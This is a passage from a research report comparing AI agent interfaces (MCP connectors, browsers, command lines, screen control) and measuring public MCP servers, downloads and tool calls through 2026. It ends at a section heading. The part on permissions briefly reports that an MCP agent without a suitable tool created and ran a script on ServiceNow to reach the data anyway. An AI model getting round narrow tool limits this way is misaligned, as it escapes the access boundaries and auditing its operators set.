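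Li and colleagues chose the applications first and then looked for servers, so their experience gives a rough idea of the supply in 2025. Many of the open-source servers they found had bugs or lacked functions the tasks required. Of the 32 servers in the final benchmark, they revised 13 and wrote 4 from scratch. They also replaced Gmail and Shopify with open-source equivalents on their own machines, because filling a realistic inbox would have meant registering hundreds of Google accounts. An ordinary user with the public servers of that time would probably have had less success than the Toolathlon scores suggest.

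The tools still had one gap. One task required updating dataset pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, but the server could only read the pages, not change them. The researchers therefore left an access token in a file and mentioned it in the request. An agent with a command line could have used the token to make the change. DeepSeek-V3.1 worked out the correct licence for the datasets, but after 28 turns it hadn't written the commands, and the pages remained unchanged.

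## Experiments comparing general-purpose tools with specialised connectors

If general-purpose tools can fill most gaps like the one in the Hugging Face server, the thousands of specialised connectors matter less than one would expect from their number. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether general-purpose tools can do this by giving the same jobs to agents with a browser, a command line, a whole computer or a set of connectors.

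### Four ways to issue a refund

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to refund $40 of order 1182. With a connector, the model looks up the order with one tool, then passes the order number and the amount to another, perhaps named `refund_order`. With a command line, the model writes its own requests to the shop's API, possibly after reading the documentation, and can use any function the API offers.

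An agent using a browser signs in to the shop's admin page, searches for the order, opens it, clicks "Refund", types the amount and confirms. It often reads the page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, links and fields. An agent using computer use looks at a screenshot and picks the coordinates to click, which also works in a desktop accounting program with no web page.

The connector fails if its developer left out partial refunds. The command line fails if the API has no refund function, or if the model formats the request incorrectly and can't find the mistake. An agent using the screen may read $40.00 as $400, or click where the button was before a redesign.

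*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) shows three of these routes applied to one job, ordering an iPad Pro through ServiceNow, a platform companies use for internal requests. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. The browser agent reached the right page but had trouble with a frame embedded in it and never completed the order. The command-line agent made formatting errors and tried addresses that didn't exist, but it recovered and placed the order at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost.

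Bad credentials can stop any of these agents, and the failure can be hard to see. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) report once misconfiguring a harness, which made its MCP server send the name of a credential instead of the credential. GitHub rejected every call. The run still looked like a partial success, with a normal cost and no error in the record, and the problem appeared only in the agent's closing message.

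### Browsers against APIs

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported the first direct comparison. It tested three GPT-4o agents on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of popular kinds of website. One agent had a browser, one had the sites' APIs, and one had both.

| Agent | Success | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 14.8% | 8.4 | $0.10 |
| API | 29.2% | 7.8 | $1.20 |
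| Both | 38.9% | 8.5 | $1.40 |

The API agent did best where the API was good. On GitLab, a code management site whose API has 988 documented functions, it completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 12.8% for the browser agent. On a copy of the forum Reddit, the API at first had only 18 functions and no way to vote on a post. Adding 13 functions raised the same model's success rate from 9.4% to 18.9%, which is direct evidence that missing interfaces can hold an agent back. But the agent that could use both the API and a browser reached 51.9% on the same site, so the browser made up for most of what the API still lacked.

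One task was to delete a product's negative reviews. The API had no function for this, and the browser agent needed too many clicks. The agent that could use both the API and the browser found the product's page with the API, then deleted the reviews in the browser.

The comparison looks very different with models newer than GPT-4o. Bechard and colleagues ran 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, a business-management system. They gave each model a browser, a command line or a popular open-source MCP server for the platform. They also tried giving two of the models a single generic tool that sends any request to the platform's API.

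| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Command line | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| One generic API tool | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |

Browser agents have caught up in task success. On WebArena in 2024, browsing trailed the API by 31 percentage points. In 2026, on GitLab tasks adapted from WebArena, the browser agent beat the command-line agent with all four models tested. The harnesses and grading also changed, so better models can't explain all of the improvement, but it is what one would expect if they make fewer mistakes per click.

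Costs changed in the opposite direction. In 2024 the API agent was expensive because it received long lists of API functions. The 2026 command-line agent received no such list and relied on the model's existing knowledge, while the browser agent had to process large page outlines and screenshots. The browser agent cost two to eight times as much per task as the command-line agent, depending on the model.

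The MCP agents did poorly mostly because of the limited tools on those particular servers. ServiceNow's server had 83 tools but none for the operations that 210 of its 330 tasks required. On the 444 tasks that all the agents could in principle do, the MCP agents' success rate rose to 51.6% with Sonnet and 60.0% with Opus, still well behind the command-line agents' 72.7% and 78.8%. Many of the remaining failures happened because a tool accepted only a few of the fields that the API allows. ERPNext's server had only seven tools, but they could create, read and update any kind of record, and the MCP agents using it came closest to matching the other agents.

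The generic API tool has a name and a schema like any other tool, so a developer could offer it through MCP. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against large catalogues of narrow tools, but only weak evidence against the protocol. The result also depends on each platform having a good API, which the platform's owner chose to build.

Agents fail on different tasks with a browser than with a command line. On ServiceNow, each tool let Sonnet complete more than 50 tasks that it failed with the other, and choosing the right tool every time would have given it a success rate of 89.1%. When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet both, it used the browser for 82% of its calls and completed 72.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than with either tool alone. Opus chose between the tools better and completed 83.0%, so it did benefit from having both.

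### Screen control with and without connectors

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, ran most of them twice, once with only the screen and once with 158 MCP tools as well. These are the results with up to 50 steps per task:

| Model | Screen only | Screen plus tools | Average steps |
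|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8, then 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3, then 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6, then 21.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7, then 20.1 |

Tools doubled the success rates of two models that were bad at using a screen, but added only three points for the best one. Current models are far better at using screens, so if that pattern holds, connectors add little to their success, though connectors may still save steps. The test also probably favours the tools, because Jia and colleagues made some of them by having o3 solve OSWorld's own tasks and packaging the code. Reviewers did, however, remove any tool that fitted only one task.

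They also report a tool invocation rate of only 36.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. This is the share of all tasks that the agent completed while also making the right choice about whether to use a tool, as judged by reviewers. The rate is low mainly because Claude completed only 43.3% of the tasks. In about 84% of those, it made the choice the reviewers considered right.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and the others only a command line. The researchers barred the command-line agents from programming freely or editing files directly, so they depended on ready-made commands for each application. Those commands are much closer to specialised connectors than to an open command line.

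GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through the commands. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% through the screen and 24.3% through the commands. The best result through the commands was 48.2%, from GPT-5.5. The commands were faster, with GPT-5.4 taking 254 seconds per task, compared with 456 through the screen.

Missing functions were again the main cause. The ready-made commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked, and gaps or errors in the commands accounted for 93.8% of a sample of failed command-line runs. After the researchers repaired the commands, success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used the graders' own checks to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get. The screen agents, by contrast, got the sequence of operations wrong or stopped early in 61.3% of their sampled failures,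 and couldn't find the right control in the rest.

On another set of tasks, the 343 in *OpenComputer* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% using the screen and took an average of 288 seconds per task. The coding agent Claude Code passed fewer using the command line but averaged 141 seconds. Agents may do best with both the screen and the command line. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a screen-only agent solved 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks when it was also given a command line, a gain of about 17 percentage points.

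### Writing a program that calls the tools

An agent can write a program that makes all its tool calls, instead of calling tools one at a time. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes how this works with MCP. The harness presents the tools as functions inside an isolated environment, the model writes one program that uses them, and the environment runs it and returns only the final result. If the program fails, the model reads the error, revises the program and runs it again.

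Suppose the shop has to refund 200 customers for a faulty kettle, and each order record is 500 tokens long. Looking up the orders one at a time adds 100,000 tokens of records to the model's context, and the harness may send the earlier ones again at every turn. A program can instead keep the records in memory and report only "200 refunds issued, 0 failed". But a mistake in the program can produce 200 wrong refunds before the model sees any of them. A harness that normally asks the user to approve each refund must either interrupt the program 200 times or ask once for the whole batch.

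Alier Forment and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported large token savings from this method, but in an engineering report with no controlled comparison. Results from Bechard and colleagues suggest that the ability to write scripts helps little on short tasks. Their agent with the generic API tool could send only one request at a time, yet it matched the command-line agent, which could write scripts, at between a fifth and just over a quarter of the cost. However, most of their tasks needed only a few requests.

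Code helps more on bulk work, at least compared with operating a screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares three command-line agents with three screen agents on 45 phone tasks, such as filtering many items by several conditions. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, using about half as many steps. The researchers named this set of tasks the "CLI-Advantage Suite", so the result shows how large the advantage can be on suitable tasks, not how often such tasks come up.

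### Command-line programs against MCP servers

Many services have both an MCP server and a command-line program, such as GitHub's `gh`. Models' training data includes years of manuals and forum answers about such command-line programs. MCP tool descriptions usually add tokens to every request, so some software developers have argued that MCP wastes money. Published estimates suggest that MCP uses about 3 to 35 times as many tokens as command-line programs.

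Alier Forment and colleagues tried to measure this with one job on GitHub, which included finding an issue, changing a file and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge the change). They used seven harnesses and five models. In the 13 cases where the same harness and model finished the job with both MCP and the command line, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run. The median was 0.93, so MCP did not consistently use more tokens. With each interface, three of 19 runs failed.

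The harness made a bigger difference. Two minimal harnesses that don't support MCP completed every run in the main test. Even with no MCP server attached, token use differed by up to 28 times between harnesses. One harness loaded GitHub's 44 tool descriptions only when the model requested them, and its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the harnesses that sent the full list each time. That last comparison is based on only four runs of one job, with mature tools on both sides. Still, a company that attributes its high bills to MCP should probably check its harness first.

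The way an interface presents its actions can also change what a model does. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, built an MCP version and a command-line version of the same actions and tested six models with both in three simulated environments. Neither version was consistently better. The command line scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP in 8. The small model Qwen3-14B completed 56.7% of household tasks with commands and only 20.1% with MCP, but did better with MCP at web shopping. For the strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the difference never exceeded four points, so the choice seems to matter less for capable models.

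### Computer use in late 2026

When OSWorld was released in 2024, people completed 72.4% of its tasks and the best agent completed less than 12.2%, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). By August 2026, the best agent scored 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the screen. The corrections make the comparison with people inexact, but agents have clearly scored above the original human baseline.

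Its successor is much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whole professional workflows that run across several applications. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) puts the median time a person needs at about 1.6 hours for each of its 108 tasks. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, lists these scores:

| Agent | Partial credit | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
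| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used only a subset. The gap between the two columns matters more to a user than the differences between rows. An agent that updates nine customer records correctly and ruins the tenth may earn most of the partial credit, but somebody still has to find the mistake.

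Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of normal delays, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower, at 65.7%. Sai cost $15.70 per task, while a person paid $30 an hour would cost about $48 for the median task. But Sai completed only 28.25% of tasks in full, so each fully correct result cost about $56.

Because of these gains, the earlier comparisons understate how well agents can now work through the screen. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, and Bechard and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.6. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial scores of 39.8% for Opus 4.7 and 35.8% for Sonnet 4.6, though both were allowed fewer steps than Fable 5.1.

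More recently, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, tested Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, such as navigating simulated rooms, using a screen and using an API. Scores for the two methods were within four points of each other, and were higher with the screen on two of the four tasks. They built the screens for agents to use, so the result may not carry over to a cluttered accounting program. They also cite a benchmark by the company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

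### The case for each approach

People who favour general-purpose tools point out that the world's software already has an interface for people. Every improvement in computer use therefore applies to all of that software at once, without any work by its owners. General-purpose tools make up a large share of developers' downloads, which fits this view. Bechard and colleagues argue that general interfaces outperform carefully designed sets of narrow ones, as general methods have often done elsewhere in AI.

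Agents using general-purpose tools can also learn some of the know-how built into connectors. Bechard and colleagues let a command-line agent keep notes on what it learned from each task. On ServiceNow, this cut the agent's average cost by 43.7% and raised its success rate by 3.4 points.

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) argues for an option between general-purpose tools and specialised connectors. Many web pages get their data through undocumented APIs, and agents could discover these and share what they find. They could then avoid slow clicking without waiting for anyone to write a connector. But an owner who never published an API may not want agents to use it, and can change it without warning.

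The argument for connectors used to rest largely on reliability, but newer experiments have weakened that argument. Cost is still a good reason to avoid the browser. At the prices Bechard and colleagues paid, 10,000 tasks a month with Opus would cost about $39,700 through a browser and $2,500 through the generic API tool. This saving is a stronger argument for APIs than for thousands of narrow connectors.

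Specialised connectors help most with permissions and auditing. A connector that can only read orders gives an agent no way to issue a refund, while a browser signed in as the shop's owner lets it do anything the owner can. A log entry with the tool's name, the order number and the amount is also easier to check than a recording of 30 clicks. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares MCP with command-line programs on 14 points and similarly puts MCP ahead on security, governance and scale, but command-line programs ahead on setup, speed and cost.

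However, narrow tools restrict an agent less than they seem to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it used the tools it had to create a script on the platform, then ran it. This was harder to audit than a plain API request. Bechard and colleagues conclude that it is better to set limits through the agent's credential. If the service offers accounts that can read orders but not refund them, such an account restricts the agent equally whether it uses a connector, a command line or a browser.

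*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using structured calls where they cover the job and the screen as a fallback, with the same permissions and records for both. That seems right for most companies today, as long as the model is good enough to choose between the two.

### Web pages that agents can read

A website's owner can also make the site easier for agents to use through a browser. *webMCP* (2025), a research proposal, adds structured information to a page so that an agent doesn't have to work out the layout. In its tests, this cut the tokens processed by 67.6% on average, while response quality fell from 98.8% to 97.9%. Complex shopping tasks were 13.1% faster, but simple logins were 19.8% slower.

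WebMCP, a proposed browser standard with almost the same name, is a separate project. It would let a page declare functions, such as refunding an order, that an agent could call while visiting the page. The agent would no longer have to find the refund button, so a redesign of the page wouldn't matter.

Such a page is in effect a connector that comes with the website, so the user doesn't have to find or install anything. The website's owner still decides which functions to declare, and an agent that needs a function the owner hasn't declared has to go back to clicking.

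### Logins, blocking and liability

Researchers ran almost all these tests on systems they controlled. WebArena's sites are copies, Bechard and colleagues ran each platform in a sealed container, and OSWorld 2.0 uses imitation websites. The researchers had no reason to block agents from these systems. Real sites may show a CAPTCHA, slow down accounts that click too fast, or forbid browsing agents in their terms, though the law on such bans is still developing. The browser's success rates are therefore likely to be too high for sites that restrict agents, but the tests don't show by how much.

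As in the MCP benchmarks, the agents started with working credentials. Bechard and colleagues' harness supplied the login details for API requests automatically, and when an OSWorld 2.0 task needs the user's authorization, a simulated user can give it. An employee whose company requires a code from a phone at each login would have to be available to provide it, or sign in beforehand, which would work only while the session lasted.

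The comparisons also leave out tasks that agents can do through only one route. Zhou and colleagues removed tasks with no meaningful counterpart in the other interface, and *OpenComputer* dropped whole applications that don't suit a command line. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out software that agents can only use through a screen. The tests also don't cover a company running thousands of agents at once, when limits on API requests or the number of virtual computers could determine which route is practical.

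Bechard and colleagues' graders checked whether the requested change had happened, but not whether anything else had changed, although a separate audit of the agents' requests found few unintended changes. Mistakes in a test have no financial consequences, but a shop that refunds the wrong customer loses money and may have to argue with the agent's developer, the connector's publisher and the payment company about who should bear the loss. A clear record of the call would help the shop argue its case, which is a reason to pay for a connector even when a browser would complete as many refunds.

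## Counts of public tools and records of their use

Researchers count public MCP servers, track downloads and study AI companies' usage records to find out how many tools exist outside experiments and how often agents use them. Nearly all of these numbers have grown quickly, but at such different rates that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

### The AI Security Institute's count

The most detailed study of what public tools do comes from Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that had "mcp server" in the name, description, tags or README (the introductory page) and at least one star (a user's bookmark). Stein then added servers from the commercial marketplace Smithery and used two popular lists of MCP servers to check that the search hadn't missed any prominent ones.

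The initial set contained 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no stars, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject anything that was only documentation or unrelated code. A server also had to define its tools clearly in its README or description. The final set contained 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing data) or action, and each server as general-purpose or narrow. It also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to read at once, so for each tool the model chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group within that field, then a single task.

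Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of labels for perception, reasoning or action and 74% of labels for a tool's broad field. Only six of them checked whether a server was general-purpose, and they agreed with the model on 72% of those labels. Raters can often agree by chance when most items belong to one category. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for perception, reasoning or action, 0.57 for the field and 0.3 for whether a server was general-purpose. The figures for action tools are therefore fairly dependable, and those for general-purpose tools much less so.

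To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the public libraries programmers use to install JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data, though these contained 42,498 tools. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because a developer who installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine every working day adds about 20 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to 500 laptops adds one.

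### A doubling time of two and a half months

Stein counted about 4,888 public tools in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase in 13 months. On average, the number of tools doubled about every 2.5 months.

This average may make the growth look more explosive than it was. The count is cumulative, so it still includes tools that developers have abandoned. It also starts two months after MCP's release, when almost any activity would have multiplied the total. If developers had published a constant 13,273 tools a month, the total would still have risen from 4,888 to 177,436 with the same average doubling time, but the last doubling would have taken almost seven months. In that case, projecting the 2.5-month average forward from February 2026 would have greatly overestimated later growth.

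The dates of individual tools are uncertain too. Stein took each server's tools from a README collected in October 2025 or February 2026 and dated them all to the server's creation. A server that began with three tools and later had twenty is therefore counted as having twenty from the start, which inflates the early totals. The count also omits servers that vanished before October 2025, which lowers those totals, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

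Each monthly download figure counts only that month's downloads, so it avoids the problem with cumulative totals. Monthly downloads rose 175-fold over the same 13 months, from 80,000 to 14 million. Developers were clearly trying out many more tools, even if some downloads came from machines reinstalling the same server.

Neither increase measures how much access grew. Access is a share of tasks and can't exceed 100%, so it could have grown 36-fold only if it had started below 3%. A programmer's agent that could already run commands and edit files in January 2025 had far more access than that.

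### The tools that developers install

The tools that developers publish differ a great deal from the ones they install:

| Group | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software development and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Action tools | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose tools | 14% | 45% |
| Tools on official servers | 5% | 58% |

Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, while general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. The two trends are closely connected, because 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action tools, such as tools that control a browser or run code. Stein attributes most of the shift towards action to general-purpose tools, including Playwright, Microsoft's server for operating a web browser.

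The increase in what agents could do therefore came largely from a few very broad tools, at least for people who install servers themselves. Thirteen servers received 79.3% of all npm downloads, and the top thirteen on PyPI received 42.9%. Most of the other servers added little to the download totals.

Because of this concentration, the general-purpose share could also move by several points if the model misclassified one of the thirteen biggest servers. For the action share, Stein also had to assume that every installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with 15 action tools and 5 perception tools therefore adds three times as much to the action total as to the perception total, even if the agent only uses it to read.

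Official servers come from legally registered companies, such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub. They contain 8,469 of the 177,436 tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The simplest explanation is that people trust a company's own connector more than a stranger's. If so, an agent's access depends more on a few hundred companies than on the thousands of volunteers who wrote most of the tools. But official servers include Microsoft's Playwright, which opens websites that Microsoft doesn't own, so their share of downloads doesn't measure how many companies have opened their own services.

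Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of published tools, but servers devoted mainly to such work received only 5% of downloads. These servers include a quickly growing number that can make payments.

### Why registries disagree

For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six marketplaces between July and September 2025. They found 17,313 distinct entries, of which 16,950 were servers and the rest were clients. They discarded over half of the entries as invalid, leaving 8,401.

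Their software removed empty placeholder projects, unmodified templates, copies of other people's projects with no independent changes, and projects with no change in the past 12 months. They checked 500 entries by hand and found that the software had identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

The 12-month "abandoned project" rule can't have caught abandoned MCP servers. MCP was less than ten months old when the collection ended, so a project unchanged for a year must have predated the protocol. A server built in January 2025 and abandoned in February would have passed. The share of servers with an active maintainer was probably lower than the share that Guo and colleagues called valid.

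Marketplaces also copy from one another or list the same projects independently. The six sites had 19,346 valid server listings between them, but only 8,060 distinct servers. Adding up the marketplaces' advertised totals would therefore count the average valid server more than twice.

Star filters also make counts differ. Stein's requirement of at least one star removes many experiments that nobody else noticed, but it may also remove a good connector for an accounting program with ten users. That connector matters to researchers studying what agents could reach, but those who want to know what most people use can safely drop it.

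Some counts of tools change because the method of counting changes. *The State of MCP Security* (2026), a report by PolicyLayer, which sells security software for MCP, covers 517,973 tools on 32,820 servers as of 1 July 2026, up from 2,031 servers a month earlier. The report counts only servers whose tool lists PolicyLayer could read, and the company most likely became better at reading them, since developers didn't build 30,000 servers in June.

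### Dead servers

A server can stay in a registry long after it stops working. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tested this by trying to start 400 servers once each, without repairing them or supplying a password. The servers were drawn at random from those in the official MCP Registry that come from npm and run on the user's own computer.

| Result | Servers | Share |
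|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or answer | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package no longer available | 2 | 0.5% |

The servers that needed credentials may work for someone with an account, so the dead share is about 38% rather than 51%. Some of the 150 failures may also have been temporary, since each server got only one attempt. But Afsar only checked that a server started and listed its tools, so a server that passed might still have failed when an agent called one of them.

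Afsar also ran the test on 24 well-known, hand-picked servers, and 16 started. That success rate was 18 percentage points higher than the earlier group's, although 24 servers is too few to measure the gap precisely. Benchmarks built on hand-picked servers, such as MCP-Atlas, probably also make the overall supply of servers look better than it is.

Servers on the internet seem no more reliable. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports successful connections to 76 of 179 listed addresses (42.5%). In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 working remote servers were unreachable about three days later. Many were apparently temporary projects on shared hosting.

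Some listings also stay in the official registry after their code is gone. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found that 17,190 of its servers pointed to a GitHub project. For 2,548 of them (15%), the project no longer existed. The registry also doesn't record which tools a server offers, so counting tools requires contacting the servers or reading their code.

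### The newest counts

Tang, Chen and Xiao published the largest recent count in October 2026, in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected 414,733 listings from 17 marketplaces, a third of them from one Chinese site. Removing listings without accessible code and merging duplicates left 124,267 servers. They then searched the code of 110,482 of these, written in the seven most common programming languages, and found 1,328,233 tools.

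This is about 7.5 times Stein's total from February, but much of the difference comes from method. Tang and colleagues kept projects without a star, which Stein would have dropped. They also read the code itself, where developers often define more tools than they mention in a README, and found 12 tools per server, compared with Stein's nine. Stein started with 73,338 candidates before filtering, while Tang and colleagues had 124,267 servers after removing duplicates. These pools aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest growth closer to twofold than sevenfold.

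Four marketplaces appear in both the 2025 and 2026 studies, which allows a better comparison:

| Marketplace | Servers listed, Guo and colleagues | Servers listed, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 16,646 | 17,858 |
| MCP Market | 14,280 | 30,136 |
| PulseMCP | 6,013 | 22,021 |
| Smithery | 6,751 | 10,338 |

Total listings on the four sites rose 84% in roughly a year, from 43,690 to 80,353. MCP.so barely grew. If the number of public servers had kept doubling every two and a half months, these sites should have had over a million listings by then. Marketplaces can change their rules or stop accepting entries, so this evidence is imperfect, but it suggests the early growth rate didn't last.

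By contrast, the official registry grew from 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026). Afsar counted 24,135 on 22 August. In February, however, the official registry was still about a tenth the size of Smithery, according to Stein. Developers with servers on other sites had good reason to register them in the official registry too, and those registrations would raise its total without adding anything new for agents to use.

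### What the tools are for

Tang and colleagues also report that only 15% of tools are for software development, compared with Stein's 67%. Most of the gap probably comes from how the studies define their categories. Stein's IT category covers the design, implementation and maintenance of all kinds of IT systems. Tang and colleagues count infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence separately, though Stein would probably have classed some tools in each as IT. Infrastructure alone accounts for another 11% of tools. The newer sample may also contain more business and media tools, but the two studies don't establish this because neither applied its categories to the other's data.

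Many tools do the same thing. Tang and colleagues used AI models to group 953,172 tools by the operation they perform and the kind of resource they act on. This produced 58,915 groups, with an average of 16 tools each. One group contains 18 tools that send an email through Gmail. They come from different authors, are written in several programming languages, and belong to projects with 0 to 1,015 stars.

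The sorting is imperfect. An AI judge, whose ratings mostly matched those of two human reviewers, rated 87% of a sample as correctly grouped and 85% of pairs within a group as comparable. But even if there were really twice as many groups, most new tools would still duplicate existing ones.

Simple text matching easily misses duplicate tools, which makes the supply look more varied than it is. Afsar looked for similar wording in the names and descriptions of 2,766 tools from the servers that started, and found no near-duplicates by different authors, evidently because authors describe the same function in their own words.

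About a quarter of the groups contain only one tool. If that tool's server stops working, an agent's only alternatives are a browser, a command line or a connector it writes itself. One of these functions is managing pronunciation dictionaries, which few offices need. A more useful count would weight each function by how often people's work requires it.

More tools also make the right one harder to find. Tang and colleagues gave four models a list of tools for tasks from MCP-Atlas, and all four did better when the list was organised by function. The gain reached 12 percentage points when the list was crowded. Part of the benefit of having more tools therefore depends on someone organising them.

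Most users never search these marketplaces and instead choose from the much smaller directory inside their AI application. Mistral, a French AI company, offered just over 60 ready-made connectors in June 2026, according to its *Bringing more control over your connectors*, though customers could add others themselves. For Claude's marketplace, a short blog post by claudenews (2026), *Claude's marketplace push feels more practical than flashy*, repeats a figure of "2,000+". It is unclear whether this means connectors, plugins or both, so the figure is a rough indication of size at best.

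### Downloads of developer kits

MCP's maintainers publish software development kits, libraries of ready-made code for building MCP clients and servers. Developers downloaded these kits more than 90 million times in November 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. By then, total downloads had just passed five billion, over 90% of them in the previous year.

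These download totals include kits for Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby. They don't correspond to numbers of servers or people, because a program that includes a kit may download it again each time an automated system tests a code change. A busy team could account for hundreds of downloads a day without building anything new for agents.

Kit downloads have an advantage over counts of servers because they include at least some of the private work that registries leave out. A bank that builds a server for its own staff won't list it in a marketplace, but its developers probably download the kit from the same public library as everyone else. The download figures can't show how much of the growth to 700 million came from such work.

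PulseMCP, which runs one of the marketplaces, estimated 67 million downloads of local servers in April 2026, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. That is far more than the 14 million in Stein's subset in February, but the two figures cover different servers, so the difference doesn't measure growth.

Download counts also cover a shrinking share of the available servers. Afsar found that, in the official registry, servers available only over the internet increased from 7,057 to 12,004 between 14 July and 22 August 2026, overtaking those that only run locally. Internet-only servers need no download, so if this continues, download counts could level off while use keeps rising.

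### Tool calls

A tool call is better evidence of use than a download because it shows that an agent tried to use the tool. By August 2026, ChatGPT users' agents were making 98 times as many MCP calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The number more than doubled in August.

The foundation gives no absolute numbers, so if ChatGPT users made very few MCP calls in January, a 98-fold increase could still leave a small total. OpenAI was expanding MCP support in ChatGPT at the time, including for action tools. This fits the claim that access drives what agents do, since people can't call tools their application doesn't offer. But OpenAI also released better models during 2026, and a better model might call tools more often even with the same connectors.

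Calls can also increase even if people request no more work, because one request may need several calls. If the average request went from two calls to six, a 98-fold rise in calls would mean that requests rose only about 33-fold. An agent that retries a failed call five times also adds five calls to the total.

Two smaller companies have released figures for their own servers. Resend, which sends email for software developers, doubled its MCP calls in a month and passed a million a month soon after the protocol's July revision. Railway, a hosting company, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% between July and August. Its most common calls included deploying software and reading logs, both routine tasks for developers. Companies with disappointing numbers have less reason to publish them, so these two are probably not typical.

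The growth rates of the various measures have little in common. The doubling times here are averages worked out from the first and last figures:

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools, Stein | January 2025 to February 2026 | 36-fold | 2.5 months |
| Monthly server downloads, Stein | January 2025 to February 2026 | 175-fold | 1.7 months |
| Listings on four marketplaces | 2025 to 2026 | 1.8-fold | about a year |
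| Official registry | 30 April to 22 August 2026 | 6.9-fold | 1.4 months |
| Monthly developer-kit downloads | November 2025 to November 2026 | 7.8-fold | 4 months |
| ChatGPT users' MCP calls | January to August 2026 | 98-fold | 1.1 months |

Growth was fastest for things that had only just started, such as MCP calls in ChatGPT, and slowest for well-established marketplaces. The rates in this table vary so widely that a forecaster who needs a single growth rate for "tools" could choose almost any figure, but should probably give the newer and slower ones more weight than the highest ones. In 2026, calls in ChatGPT rose much faster than marketplace listings, so agents were probably using existing services more heavily as well as gaining new ones.

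### What people use agents for

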